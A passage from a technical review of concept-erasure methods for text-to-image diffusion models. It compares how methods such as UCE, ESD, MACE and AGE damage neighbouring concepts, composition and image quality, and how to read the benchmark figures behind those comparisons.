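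After erasing cats, goats or seals, Amara and colleagues also prompted for two unrelated subjects, houses and hot-air balloons, and CLIP recognised them every time with every method. This is hard to reconcile with SEE's large average losses. The base model also drew these easy subjects correctly every time, so the test could have missed a modest decline. Still, the result suggests that models can usually draw simple pictures of distant subjects after an erasure.

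**Picture quality.** Erasing a concept can distort pictures of related subjects even when the subjects remain recognisable. Amara and colleagues measured these distortions with a model trained on detailed human ratings, which gives higher scores to less distorted pictures. Erasing "cat" lowered the score for related concepts from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. UCE therefore distorted pictures at least as much as the other two methods, although it kept more of the related concepts recognisable. The faults included misaligned body parts, cropped or shrunken subjects, nonsensical text and blurring.

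Visual appeal scores changed less consistently. Erasing "cat" lowered them by seven to nine points, but erasing "lock" did not lower them.

People also noticed the decline that the automated scores showed. Eleven participants each compared 50 pairs of pictures of non-target concepts, one from the base model and one from a UCE model. They generally preferred the base model's pictures for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them. Their answers were closer to neutral on how well the picture matched its label. Nine other people gave similar answers for AdvUnlearn. Both groups were small, and at least the first came from the researchers' own institution.

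The benchmark used each method's default list of concepts to retain, so a developer who listed the right related concepts might get better results. Amara and colleagues tested this by adding animals such as tigers and panthers to the list one at a time while erasing cats. Images of the added animals improved, but they still had distortions and did not return to their original quality. As the list grew, cats also began to reappear. Adding unrelated concepts such as houses and boats did not prevent the distortions.

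Erasing synonyms along with the target raised the average distortion score for similar-looking objects from 71.9 to 78.3, where higher is better. Erasing unrelated concepts along with the target did not improve the score (71.4).

*EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that applies 13 measures to five erasure methods, also reports that the methods struggle with non-target concepts that look like the target. Some methods amplified the base model's gender and ethnicity bias, so erasure can change which people appear in a picture.

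### Characters, celebrities and art styles

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It left out common objects such as cups because people are unlikely to ask developers to erase them. Instead, it used 33 more realistic targets: ten celebrities, ten art styles, ten characters or other intellectual property, and three kinds of unsafe content.

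Their test for over-erasure chooses the neighbours automatically, so researchers can't pick only those their method handles well. For each target, it takes the 100 words from the dictionary database WordNet that are closest to it according to CLIP. It then generates ten images of each from the prompt "a photo of" that word and counts how many show the right thing. Some of the words closest to an unsafe target may be unsafe themselves, in which case losing them isn't damage.

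The methods included Safe Latent Diffusion, Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia. Concept Ablation trains the model to draw something else in place of the target concept, and Selective Amnesia adapts techniques for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones.

| Method | All targets: target still appears | All targets: neighbours drawn | Celebrities: target still appears | Celebrities: neighbours drawn |
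|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.9% | 59.2% | 62.8% | 48.2% |
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% | 0.1% | 37.1% |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1% | 52.8% | 2.2% | 42.9% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.8% | 50.2% | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Receler | 8.6% | 31.6% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| MACE | 14.8% | 30.6% | 0.2% | 24.1% |
| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% | 8.5% | 20.4% |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 13.1% | 0.2% | 9.9% |

Across all targets, the methods that erased least also did the least damage. However, damage varied even among methods that erased thoroughly. UCE, MACE and Selective Amnesia all removed the celebrity almost completely, but UCE kept 37% of the neighbours, MACE 24% and Selective Amnesia 10%. For celebrities at least, much of the damage was therefore not necessary for thorough erasure.

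Unsafe content was harder to remove. ESD cut the share of pictures containing it from 64.7% to 34.3%, but the share containing neighbours also fell, from 60.9% to 12.4%. With UCE, neighbours still appeared in 57.1% of pictures, but so did unsafe content in 60.3%.

Moon and colleagues examined Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, in more detail. After they erased it, the share of correct pictures for "banana" fell from 80% to 20% with ESD and 10% with Receler. For "lemon", it fell from 90% to 30% and 10%. In one example, the model still drew a banana after erasure with MACE, but in the wrong colour. They tested only ten images per word, so a difference of one or two would mean little, but these falls are six to eight images. They suggest that the methods removed some of the model's ability to draw yellow things along with Pikachu. A developer who protected only other cartoon characters would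 miss this damage.

The loss did not show up in FID. After MACE erased celebrities, the FID on everyday captions was 12.98, slightly better than the base model's 13.20, even though the share of neighbours had halved.

Moon and colleagues also tested whether models still draw the other things in a prompt that includes the target. For 1,000 prompts per target, a language model listed the other physical things in the prompt, and a vision-language model checked whether they appeared. The researchers left out unsafe content because it tends to affect the whole prompt. The base model drew 56.4% of the other things. Concept Ablation raised this to 60.1%, and Receler scored lowest at 49.7%. Moon and colleagues suggest that removing the target can help because the model then has one fewer thing to combine. Neighbours requested in their own right therefore suffered much more than other objects in the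 same prompt as the target, although this test did not check layout or counting.

### Do newer methods and models do better?

Some newer methods reportedly do almost no harm to related concepts, but their developers often choose which concepts to test. Upman and colleagues, for example, used Pikachu, dogs and legislators to check what CARE preserved after erasing other cartoon characters. Testing only three concepts could easily miss damage to others.

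Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) propose TICoE in *Beyond Text Prompts*, using the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. TICoE describes the concept to be erased with a range of prompts and trains on generated pictures of it. In their own test of related concepts, they erased guns and then asked for phones, cameras and umbrellas, which can resemble a gun in shape or use. They also asked for dolphins, whales and goldfish after erasing tench, a freshwater fish.

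TICoE's scores stayed close to the base model's. CLIP recognised 92.1% of its cameras, compared with 92.5% for the base model, 87.3% for UCE and 68.3% for ESD. For goldfish, the scores were 96.3% for TICoE, 98.2% for the base model, 59.6% for UCE and 75.9% for ESD. Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also uses pictures, did worst, with 39.7% for cameras and 48.2% for goldfish. Using pictures of a target can evidently increase the damage to other subjects if the method also learns to suppress shapes or settings that merely appear with the target.

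This evidence is promising but narrow. Judging by the percentages, each score is probably based on only about 45 to 65 images, so one image can change it by about two points. Li and colleagues did not include harder cases such as water pistols or carp. TICoE is also sensitive to its settings. Its preservation score was 92.1% at the default settings but fell to 71.4% when they halved the weight on the visual features, and to 74.6% when they used 100 training images instead of 200.

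The same experiments show that describing the target more broadly can make a model worse at generating related subjects. When Li and colleagues gave UCE the range of gun prompts they had written for TICoE, adversarial prompts succeeded 20% of the time, down from 36%. But UCE's preservation score fell to 39.7%, compared with 87.3% for cameras in the original test.

*Mosaic* tests erasure on FLUX.1-dev, a newer flow-matching model that can put several named characters into one scene. Mosaic trains a small adapter for each target and applies it only in the part of the picture where that target is forming. Its benchmark has about 28,000 prompts, each with two or three targets, such as Mario and a polar bear, and measures how many of the scene's other elements remain.

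With two characters to erase, Mosaic succeeded in 55% of cases and kept 92.5% of the other elements, while MACE succeeded in 29% and kept 81%. EraseAnything, a method designed for Flux, kept 93.4% but succeeded in only 4% of cases, so its high preservation score is weak evidence that it erases precisely. With one character and one object to erase, Mosaic's success rate fell to 34%, but it still kept 92% of the other elements.

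These scores do not measure how erasing Mario affects a neighbour such as Luigi when a user asks for Luigi alone. The comparison may favour Mosaic, because its developers designed the benchmark and had to adapt MACE to Flux themselves.

*FlowErase-OPD* does test separate objects, on the related model FLUX.1 Schnell. It erases ten ImageNet objects one at a time with several methods, and uses a classifier to check for the target and the other nine. It also measures FID on 10,000 everyday captions, for which the base model scores 43.6 (lower is better).

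| Method | Target still recognised | Other nine objects recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 54.8% | 55.4% | 46.7 |
| EraseAnything | 79.0% | 71.7% | 43.1 |
| DVE | 3.8% | 19.4% | 23.7 |
| FlowErase-RL | 0.8% | 98.1% | 46.1 |

ESD and EraseAnything barely distinguished between the target and the other objects. DVE removed the target but also lost most of the others, even though it had by far the best FID. Only FlowErase-RL removed the target and kept the rest. Its 98.1% result shows that precise erasure is possible on a newer model, at least for objects as different as churches, golf balls and petrol pumps, but more similar objects would be a harder test.

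FlowErase-OPD, the newer method that the paper proposes, was not scored on other objects. It combines separately trained FlowErase-RL models into one that erases all ten objects at once, so none is left to serve as a non-target. The developers could have tested additional objects, but instead judged retention by FID and CLIP scores, which had failed to reveal DVE's losses.

Their experiments also show why it is hard to remove nudity without affecting how a model generates people. To preserve the model's general abilities, they trained it to imitate the base model on everyday captions, many of which describe people. This improved FID and CLIP scores but raised the rate at which nudity still appeared from 11.3% to 32.6%. The rate fell back to 11.0% only when the training was automatically adjusted to focus on whichever target was hardest to erase.

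## What happens to layout, counting and attributes?

After a concept is removed, a model may still be able to draw a bench and a car but not a green bench next to a red car. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested for this kind of damage by removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 16 methods, one of them in two versions. They then gave the 17 altered models harmless prompts about several objects and their colours, numbers and positions, taken from the standard benchmarks T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval and excluding any that mentioned nudity. A method that removed only nudity would have left every score unchanged.

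### How the benchmarks score a picture

*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) has 300 test prompts for each of eight categories and a scoring method chosen to suit each category.

| Category | Example | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, shape and texture (three categories) | "a green bench and a red car" | A vision-language model gives the probability that the picture shows a green bench and the probability that it shows a red car. The score is their product |
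| 2D-spatial | "a girl on the left of a horse" | A detector finds both objects and compares the centres of their boxes |
| 3D-spatial | "a girl in front of a horse" | The same detector works with a model that estimates depth |
| Numeracy | "one pear and three knives" | Half the points are for showing each kind of object, and half for the right number |
| Non-spatial | Someone holding, wearing or watching something | CLIP score |
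| Complex | "a room with a blue chair, a black table, and yellow curtains" | Average of the CLIP, attribute and detector scores |

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses shorter prompts in six tasks. A prompt may ask for one object, two different objects, two to four of the same object, one object in a given colour, two objects in given positions, or two objects in different colours. A detector finds the objects, and CLIP judges each one's colour with the background greyed out. An image passes only if everything in the prompt is correct, and the standard test uses four images per prompt. GenEval's verdicts agreed with people's on 83% of images, while two people agreed with each other on 88%.

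### Which abilities suffer most?

The table shows the results on T2I-CompBench++. Its average changes are the ones Komaei Koma and colleagues report, which match only 14 of their 17 models. The median is the change for the middle model when all 17 are ranked.

| Category | Base model's score | Average change | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D-spatial | 0.117 | −41% | −31% |
| Colour | 0.357 | −29% | −15% |
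| Texture | 0.397 | −26% | −14% |
| Numeracy | 0.449 | −23% | −5% |
| 3D-spatial | 0.299 | −20% | −7% |
| Complex | 0.313 | −18% | −7% |
| Shape | 0.326 | −10% | +6% |
| Non-spatial | 0.308 | −7% | −2% |

Across all 17 models, scores fall by an average of 38% on 2D-spatial prompts and 26% on colour prompts. Three methods, EraseDiff, Scissorhands and SalUn, greatly increase these averages because they lost between 48% and 84% of the base model's overall score. The median loss, which better represents a typical method, is still large on 2D-spatial prompts but small on counting.

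The small change for non-spatial relations is weak evidence that models can still draw people holding or watching things, because the CLIP score for this category barely differs even between very different models. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it was 0.308 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.313 for the much newer FLUX.1, while ratings by the vision-language model GPT-4V rose from 0.77 to 0.92. EraseDiff lost 95% of its shape score but only 36% of its non-spatial score, so a picture can keep most of its non-spatial score while showing almost nothing the user asked for.

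Methods also differ widely. SPM, UCE and ACE (a method meant to resist image editing as well as generation) all stayed within about 1% of the base model's overall score. SAFREE lost 8%, ESD 11%, MACE 17% and AdvUnlearn 37%. Weak erasure may partly explain SPM's result, because SPM removed nudity for only 59% of the unsafe prompts. ACE also kept its score close to the base model's, but it removed nudity for 99.5% of them.

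A good overall score can hide a large loss in one category. ACE's overall score did not change, but its 2D-spatial score fell by 31%, as did SAFREE's. UCE's overall score rose by 1% while its 2D-spatial score fell by 22%. The overall score is a simple average of the eight categories, and the base model's 2D-spatial score is so low that losing all of it would reduce the average by less than 5%.

### Are objects misplaced or missing?

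An image can fail a position test because an object is in the wrong place or because it is missing. GenEval helps separate these faults because it also tests whether two objects appear when the prompt doesn't specify their positions. The last column of the table gives the number of correct images out of 400, calculated from the reported scores.

| Method | One object | Two objects | One object's colour | Counting | Position: correct images |
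|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.5% | 35.1% | 70.7% | 28.1% | 13 |
| ACE | 93.8% | 34.3% | 73.1% | 29.1% | 11 |
| SPM | 94.7% | 32.3% | 70.2% | 30.9% | 14 |
| UCE | 92.8% | 26.8% | 69.4% | 28.8% | 8 |
| Receler | 94.4% | 25.8% | 70.2% | 26.9% | 8 |
| ESD | 90.3% | 24.0% | 66.5% | 20.9% | 9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 93.1% | 19.9% | 64.9% | 25.9% | 8 |
| MACE | 89.7% | 24.2% | 54.8% | 23.1% | 4 |

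Most of these models could still draw one object almost as well as before but were much worse at drawing two. In the clearest case, AdvUnlearn still drew a single object 93% of the time, but its score for two objects fell from 35% to 20%. Its trouble with two objects may also explain why it lost only 8% on GenEval's counting task but 50% on numeracy in T2I-CompBench++, where many prompts combine different kinds of object.

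Missing objects could account for much of the apparent damage to layout. If ESD lost objects as often in the position task as in the two-object task, but placed the remaining ones as well as the base model did, it would get about nine position images right, which matches its actual result. The same calculation gives seven for AdvUnlearn and ten for UCE, which each got eight. These counts are too small to be conclusive, but they can be explained without any loss of the ability to tell left from right.

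ACE, by contrast, drew two objects almost as often as the base model, but its score on the 2D-spatial prompts of T2I-CompBench++ fell 31%. ACE may have disturbed the objects' positions or made the model worse at drawing people, who appear in many of those prompts.

Colour shows a similar pattern. Receler's score for colouring one object fell by only 1%, but its score on T2I-CompBench++ prompts with two coloured objects fell by 19%. ESD's scores fell by 6% and 27%, and AdvUnlearn's by 8% and 52%. The models could still produce colours, but they may have given a colour to the wrong object, as happened after Saha and colleagues erased everyday objects, or left one of the objects out. Both faults lower the T2I-CompBench++ colour score, so the score alone cannot distinguish them. GenEval's sixth task, which tests two objects in different colours, would have been a useful check, but Komaei Koma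 and colleagues do not report it.

### How much do the percentages mean?

Percentage changes in the position score can be misleading because the base model is poor at this task. Komaei Koma and colleagues report that UCE's position score fell by 38.5%, from 0.033 to 0.020. GenEval has 100 position prompts, so with four images per prompt, the number of correct images fell from 13 to eight, and SPM's reported improvement of 7.7% is one extra image. The published percentages fit these counts exactly. A difference of five images could easily be chance.

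Even the base model's score is uncertain. When Ghosh and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 themselves, it scored only 0.01 on position, or about four correct images. Yousaf and colleagues excluded position and the task of giving two objects different colours from their comparison because the base model did too badly on them for the results to be informative.

The fall in two-object scores is more convincing. The base model got about 139 of 396 images right and UCE about 106, a difference unlikely to arise by chance if the images were independent. The 2D-spatial result on T2I-CompBench++ also has broader support than the result on GenEval's position task, since it uses three times as many prompts and 16 of the 17 models scored below the base model. But that base score is low too, so small absolute changes still appear as large percentages.

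Results for one method can also vary between studies. On GenEval, excluding position, MACE lost 15% in Komaei Koma and colleagues' tests but 40% in Yousaf and colleagues'. AdvUnlearn lost about 10% in the first study and 11% in the second. Both studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the difference in MACE's results probably comes from how each group trained or configured it.

Eleven of the 17 altered models scored higher on shape than the base model, with RECE improving the most, by 19%. Moon and colleagues' suggestion that removing a concept can leave a model with less to combine cannot explain these gains, because the prompts did not contain the target. Komaei Koma and colleagues interpret the result as meaning that erasure affects coarse shapes less than colours or positions.

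Measurement error may better explain many of the gains. The base model scored 0.326 on shape in this study but 0.358 in Huang and colleagues' tests, and only four of the 11 altered models scored above the higher figure. The shape score also correlates only weakly with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.80 for colour. SPM's 10% gain on GenEval's counting task is about nine more correct images out of 320, which could also be chance.

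These tests would be more informative with better base models. On 2D-spatial prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 scores 0.320 and FLUX.1 scores 0.286, both more than twice the score of Stable Diffusion 1.4. An altered version of either model could lose more ability, and the same percentage drop in score would correspond to more images.

GenEval also has a problem with newer systems. *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method to help image models follow multi-part prompts, describes the original benchmark as substantially saturated and its automatic checker as out of date. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 EPIC images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 correct. If the checker makes that many mistakes, it could easily hide or exaggerate a modest side effect.

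### Why do UCE and SPM look almost harmless here?

On GenEval's single-object task, UCE and SPM scored slightly above the base model. They did much worse on SEE, Saha and colleagues' benchmark of everyday objects, where models altered with either method often failed to draw objects that had not been erased.

GenEval takes its object names from the 80 categories of the COCO dataset, and SEE uses all of these except "person", so the objects can't explain the difference. The erased concepts were different, though. In SEE, the erased concept was one of the everyday objects, so some of the others were closely related to it, whereas Komaei Koma and colleagues erased nudity, which has little in common with objects such as cups and benches.

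Prompt wording matters too, because GenEval's single-object prompts are simple ones like "a photo of a bench" and lack SEE's odd combinations of attributes. The two benchmarks also use different models to check the pictures, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

UCE and SPM did little damage to simple pictures of things unrelated to nudity, but this does not mean they are harmless in general. The non-target content closest to nudity is people, their bodies and their clothes. Neither compositional benchmark tests these in any depth, so good scores on benches and cars are weak evidence that a model can still draw a swimmer or a dancer.

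### Can the composition stay the same when the target is removed?

*Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) presents a fine-tuning method called PAIR. When a prompt contains nudity, PAIR is meant to change only that part of the picture and leave the rest of the composition alone.

They first generated 1,100 pictures of nudity with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and discarded the 27 in which a classifier found no nudity. An image editor then added clothes to the people and tried to keep the pose and background the same. Dropping the 73 pairs whose two pictures differed most in structure left 1,000 pairs of unsafe and safe pictures.

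Training starts from a noisy version of the unsafe picture. A frozen copy of the base model predicts the noise twice, once guided by the unsafe picture and its caption and once by the safe ones. The model under training sees only the unsafe caption, and learns to predict

new prediction = safe − η × (unsafe − safe)

with η = 7. This is ESD's formula with the safe prediction in place of the unprompted one.

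The replacement matters because the two pictures share a background. Suppose the safe and unsafe predictions are both 0.5 for one number in the part of the latent that covers a wall. Their difference is zero, so the new prediction is also 0.5 and the wall doesn't change there. ESD compares the unsafe prediction with the unprompted one, which contains no information about that wall, so it would usually change the number. In practice, the edited pictures don't match perfectly, and a high η magnifies any accidental difference between them.

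After this stage, PAIR repeats the training with captions alone, because users will later supply only text.

**Choosing which weights to change.** Kim and colleagues also found that the more fine-tuning rotated the model's weight vectors, the less of the original structure survived. PAIR therefore trains a small adapter that treats the direction and length of these vectors separately:

W_new = m × (W_old + BA) / ‖W_old + BA‖

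The fraction gives the direction of each column of the weight matrix, m gives its length, and B and A are small matrices that training adjusts. To choose their starting values, PAIR uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly the training loss reacts to a small change in a weight. It gives each row i of the matrix the importance

Iᵢ = √(Σⱼ F_unsafe,ᵢⱼ / F_safe,ᵢⱼ)

and concentrates the adapter on rows where this is high. These rows matter a lot for the unsafe pictures but little for the safe ones. The adapter contains only 0.05% as many parameters as the full model.

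Kim and colleagues compared each method's pictures with the base model's, using SSIM for nudity and DINOv2 similarity for Van Gogh's style. The table shows both scores multiplied by 100. AGE, an earlier method, replaces the target with a related concept chosen from text alone.

| Method | Nudity remains | SSIM | Van Gogh's style remains | DINOv2 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.0% | – | 59.7% | – |
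| SPM | 25.0% | 80.7 | 7.0% | 87.3 |
| PAIR | 2.7% | 75.1 | 1.0% | 83.6 |
| ESD | 8.0% | 74.6 | 0.7% | 74.3 |
| RECE | 6.3% | 72.0 | 2.3% | 82.9 |
| AGE | 8.0% | 71.3 | 0.0% | 76.6 |
| MACE | 2.7% | 70.5 | – | – |
| Co-Erasing | 8.3% | 67.2 | 1.0% | 69.0 |

PAIR removed more nudity than ESD, but its SSIM was only half a point higher. PAIR and MACE both left nudity in 2.7% of pictures, but PAIR's SSIM was almost five points higher than MACE's. For Van Gogh, PAIR's DINOv2 similarity was nine points higher than ESD's but less than one point higher than RECE's.

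SPM had the highest similarity scores partly because it removed less of the target concept. Likewise, when Kim and colleagues deliberately spoiled all 1,000 training pairs, SSIM rose from 75.1 to 78.1, but the share of pictures with nudity also rose, from 2.7% to 11.3%.

The pairs may contribute less to a stable layout than the method's design suggests. With ESD's loss in place of the paired one, the same adapter still reached an SSIM of 75.0. The choice of layers made more difference, as training layers outside cross-attention lowered SSIM to 70.5 and made everyday pictures worse. The paired loss did improve erasure, cutting the share of pictures with nudity from 6.3% to 2.7%.

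People judged PAIR more favourably. Fifty participants saw the base model's picture alongside versions from PAIR, ESD, RECE and AGE, and chose PAIR's 49% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. However, participants were told to prioritise removing nudity over preserving the scene, so some votes may reflect better erasure rather than better preservation.

The benefit also varied between base models. PAIR had a higher SSIM than ESD on Stable Diffusion 2.1 (82.0 compared with 76.0) and FLUX.1-dev (79.3 compared with 77.0), but a lower one on SDXL (85.3 compared with 89.1). PAIR removed more nudity than ESD on all three models. On SDXL, it left nudity in 12% of pictures, compared with 18% for ESD.

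Removing whole characters changes a picture much more than adding clothes to a person. In tests on FLUX.1-dev with two cartoon characters to erase, *Mosaic* reports an SSIM of only 0.37 for both its own method and MACE, and 0.38 for EraseAnything. EraseAnything changed the pictures about as much as Mosaic's method did, but rarely removed the characters.

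## When do images collapse into generic or broken output?

The most severe side effect is collapse, in which different prompts yield nearly the same generic or broken picture. Ordinary erasure tests can't detect it, because a model that draws only black squares never draws the target concept and so gets a perfect score. Three of the models that Komaei Koma and colleagues tested came close to this extreme.

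### Perfect erasure scores from broken models

Komaei Koma and colleagues measured erasure with 200 I2P prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 always drew nudity. They then had ChatGPT neutralise each prompt, and a vision-language model scored how well the new pictures matched the neutralised prompts. They also measured FID on 10,000 everyday captions. The table shows 12 of their 17 altered models:

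| Method | Erasure rate | Match to neutralised prompts | Change in match | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0.273 | – | 17.87 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | 0.242 | −11.4% | 18.49 |
| ResAlign-s | 100% | 0.160 | −41.4% | 18.66 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.097 | −64.5% | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | 0.070 | −74.4% | 22.97 |
| Scissorhands | 100% | 0.053 | −80.6% | 49.49 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.020 | −92.7% | 73.11 |
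| ACE | 99.5% | 0.233 | −14.7% | 18.34 |
| RECE | 97.5% | 0.240 | −12.1% | 17.78 |
| Receler | 95.0% | 0.262 | −4.0% | 18.18 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.268 | −1.8% | 18.24 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.173 | −36.6% | 18.82 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 32.0% | 0.255 | −6.6% | 17.71 |

Six models have the same perfect erasure score, but their retention ranges from nearly intact to almost nothing. In example images from the models with the worst retention, SalUn and Scissorhands defaulted to repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, while EraseDiff put a generic figure in the centre regardless of the positions specified in the prompt. Komaei Koma and colleagues used different seeds for different prompts, so the starting noise does not explain the repetition.

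They didn't count how often this happened, but their GenEval results suggest it was common. The base model drew a single requested object correctly 92.5% of the time, compared with 33% for SalUn, 6% for EraseDiff and 4% for Scissorhands. SalUn probably collapsed only partially, because its FID was 23, and a model that drew brick walls for most everyday captions would have a much higher FID.

These results also depend on how the researchers trained each model. *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* reports that EraseDiff removes nudity from the same base model while preserving its general usefulness. Different training settings could explain the disagreement.

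AdvUnlearn's damage is harder to spot because its FID is almost identical to ResAlign-u's. But its match to neutralised prompts fell by 65%, compared with 11% for ResAlign-u. FID doesn't measure how well images match their prompts, and the everyday captions used to compute it are mostly far from nudity, whereas neutralised prompts are as close to nudity as harmless prompts can be. AdvUnlearn could still draw single objects, so it had not collapsed in general. The damage seems concentrated in prompts close to nudity and in prompts with several objects, where the model often left out the first object.

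Thorough erasure does not require this much damage. ACE left nudity in only one of the 200 pictures, and its match to neutralised prompts fell by 15%. ResAlign is meant to keep a concept erased even if someone later fine-tunes the model. Its ResAlign-u version gives more weight to preserving the model's abilities, while ResAlign-s gives more weight to safety. On these prompts, retention was 30 percentage points lower with ResAlign-s than with ResAlign-u, with no gain in safety, although ResAlign-s might help against attacks or later fine-tuning.

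Komaei Koma and colleagues describe an inverse relationship between erasure and retention, but there are many exceptions. Receler erased three times as much nudity as Forget-Me-Not and retained slightly more. MACE erased less than ACE and also retained less.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 may also be unusually fragile. *FlowErase-RL* suggests that the model's small size makes it easier to damage, as well as making concepts easier to erase. This is only a hypothesis, and nobody has repeated the 17-model comparison on a current model.

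### Training with no stopping point

Images can collapse when the training loss has no limit. The simplest way to make a diffusion model forget something is gradient ascent, which increases the squared error of its noise predictions on pictures of the target. If the true value is 0.3, a prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.04, a prediction of 10 has an error of about 94, and a prediction of 100 has an error of almost 10,000. Predictions further from the true value always score better, so training has no natural end point. The model uses the same weights for every other prompt, so those images can break too.

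Researchers have described this failure most clearly in language models. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) calls it "catastrophic collapse", in which forgetting improves briefly before the model's usefulness drops to zero and it generates gibberish. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), the error on text the model should have retained exploded within tens of training steps.

*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tried to remove airplanes from a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Gradient ascent and training with random labels both damaged the images of other classes. After gentler fine-tuning on the remaining classes, the model still generated airplanes.

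Gradient ascent can work if the developer stops early. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, applied it to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using four photographs of the target and four or five passes through them. After they erased one concept, FID and CLIP scores on everyday captions hardly changed. But when they erased three objects in a row, using four passes instead of three significantly damaged other concepts, even though each pass is only two training steps at a batch size of two.

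Another safeguard is to limit the size of the forgetting update. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025) holds it to about 10% of the size of the update that preserves the remaining data. This guarantees that, with small enough steps, the error on the remaining data keeps falling.

A loss with a fixed destination, such as ESD's, does have a stopping point, but training can still pass through broken states on the way. Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence*, compared three losses that move the target towards a substitute. If E is the squared error between the new prediction and the substitute's, the three updates are

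squared error: ∇E

Hellinger: e^(−E) × ∇E

χ²: e^(E) × ∇E

where ∇E is the gradient of E with respect to the weights. When E is 2, the Hellinger update is about a seventh as large as the ordinary one, and the χ² update is more than seven times as large. The Hellinger loss therefore holds back the examples that would otherwise change the model most.

In one example, training with squared error suddenly produced degenerate images partway through, but the images had recovered by step 500. With the Hellinger loss, the images stayed stable throughout. A developer who stopped squared-error training at the wrong moment could therefore end up with a broken model that longer training would have repaired.

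The gentler Hellinger loss also did less lasting damage than squared error. After Novello and colleagues erased Salvador Dalí's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP recognised Snoopy in 100% of pictures with Hellinger and 67% with squared error. Both losses removed Dalí's style about equally well, but neither protected Van Gogh's, for which recognition fell from 100% to about half. When they erased Grumpy Cat, Hellinger preserved other concepts better but left the cat recognisable in 70% of pictures, compared with 53% for squared error.

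EraseDiff's collapse needs another explanation, because its loss is not unbounded. It trains the model to respond to the target as it would to some other concept:

erasure loss = ‖prediction for the other concept − prediction for the target‖²

*Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* defines this loss using two predictions from the model under training. A model that ignored its prompt completely would make the same prediction both times, so its erasure loss would be zero. Only the separate retention objective discourages this solution. This would be consistent with Komaei Koma and colleagues' results, but those results don't establish that it caused the generic figures.

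### A poor choice of substitute

Many methods replace every removed concept with the same substitute, usually an empty prompt, so the output is generic by design. When the removed concept overlaps with others, the output for those concepts can also become more generic in the same way.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested how much the choice of substitute matters. They chose 25 objects in five groups, including dogs, vehicles and musical instruments, and generated 500 pictures of each with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted a picture as correct if the right object was among an image classifier's top five predictions. They then erased one object at a time and measured how much accuracy dropped for the others.

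When Bui and colleagues erased the English springer, a dog breed, by substituting an empty prompt, the model also got worse at drawing other breeds, but mostly not at drawing other groups of concepts. Oboes and bell cotes (small bell towers) were exceptions, and the model got worse at drawing them whichever concept was erased. The base model had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most other concepts. Concepts that a model already draws unreliably may therefore be the most easily damaged, even when they are unrelated to the target.

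Bui and colleagues next erased one object from each group with seven different substitutes:

| Substitute | Example for "English springer" or "garbage truck" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Waste collection vehicle | Least damage to others, but the weakest erasure |
| Close relative (two tested) | Clumber spaniel, moving van | Best preservation among substitutes that erased the target well |
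| General category | Dog | Less consistent than a close relative |
| Unrelated concept (two tested) | An object from another group | About as much damage as an empty prompt |
| Empty prompt | – | More damage than a close relative |

A closely related concept probably works well as a replacement because the model has to change less. Turning one spaniel into another needs a smaller adjustment than turning it into no specific subject.

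Their method, AGE, searches for a substitute automatically during training. It looks for the concept that maximises

‖new(target) − old(substitute)‖² + λ‖new(substitute) − old(substitute)‖²

while the model's weights change to minimise the same quantity. Here "new" and "old" are the noise predictions of the altered and base models, and λ is a weight, not a steering strength. The first term is small for synonyms, so the search avoids them. The second is large for concepts that the erasure is damaging, which tend to be close relatives. Choosing one of these as the substitute also protects it.

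AGE preserved other objects best of four methods when Bui and colleagues erased five objects at once and tested five others. A classifier's first guess was right for 73.6% of AGE's pictures of the other objects, compared with 78.0% for the base model, 47.4% for MACE, 41.2% for ESD and 23.4% for UCE. By the same measure, all four methods removed at least 95% of the targets. UCE had mild effects in several earlier tests, so its poor result here is further evidence that a method's damage depends heavily on the targets and settings.

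A substitute that protects other concepts may still be wrong for the user's prompt. When AGE erased nudity, the substitutes it found along the way included "model", "drawing" and "toy". A user who asks for a man in front of a mirror could therefore get a toy instead, which is safe but not what they requested.

Language models don't reliably choose good substitutes either. Fuchi and Takagi asked ChatGPT to suggest them for UCE. "Fruit" worked reasonably well for bananas, and "Paris" turned the Eiffel Tower into views of the city, but "Internet meme" for Grumpy Cat badly degraded the pictures. ESD, which doesn't use a named substitute, produced an image of an unrelated building when the prompt described Grumpy Cat lying in the sun.

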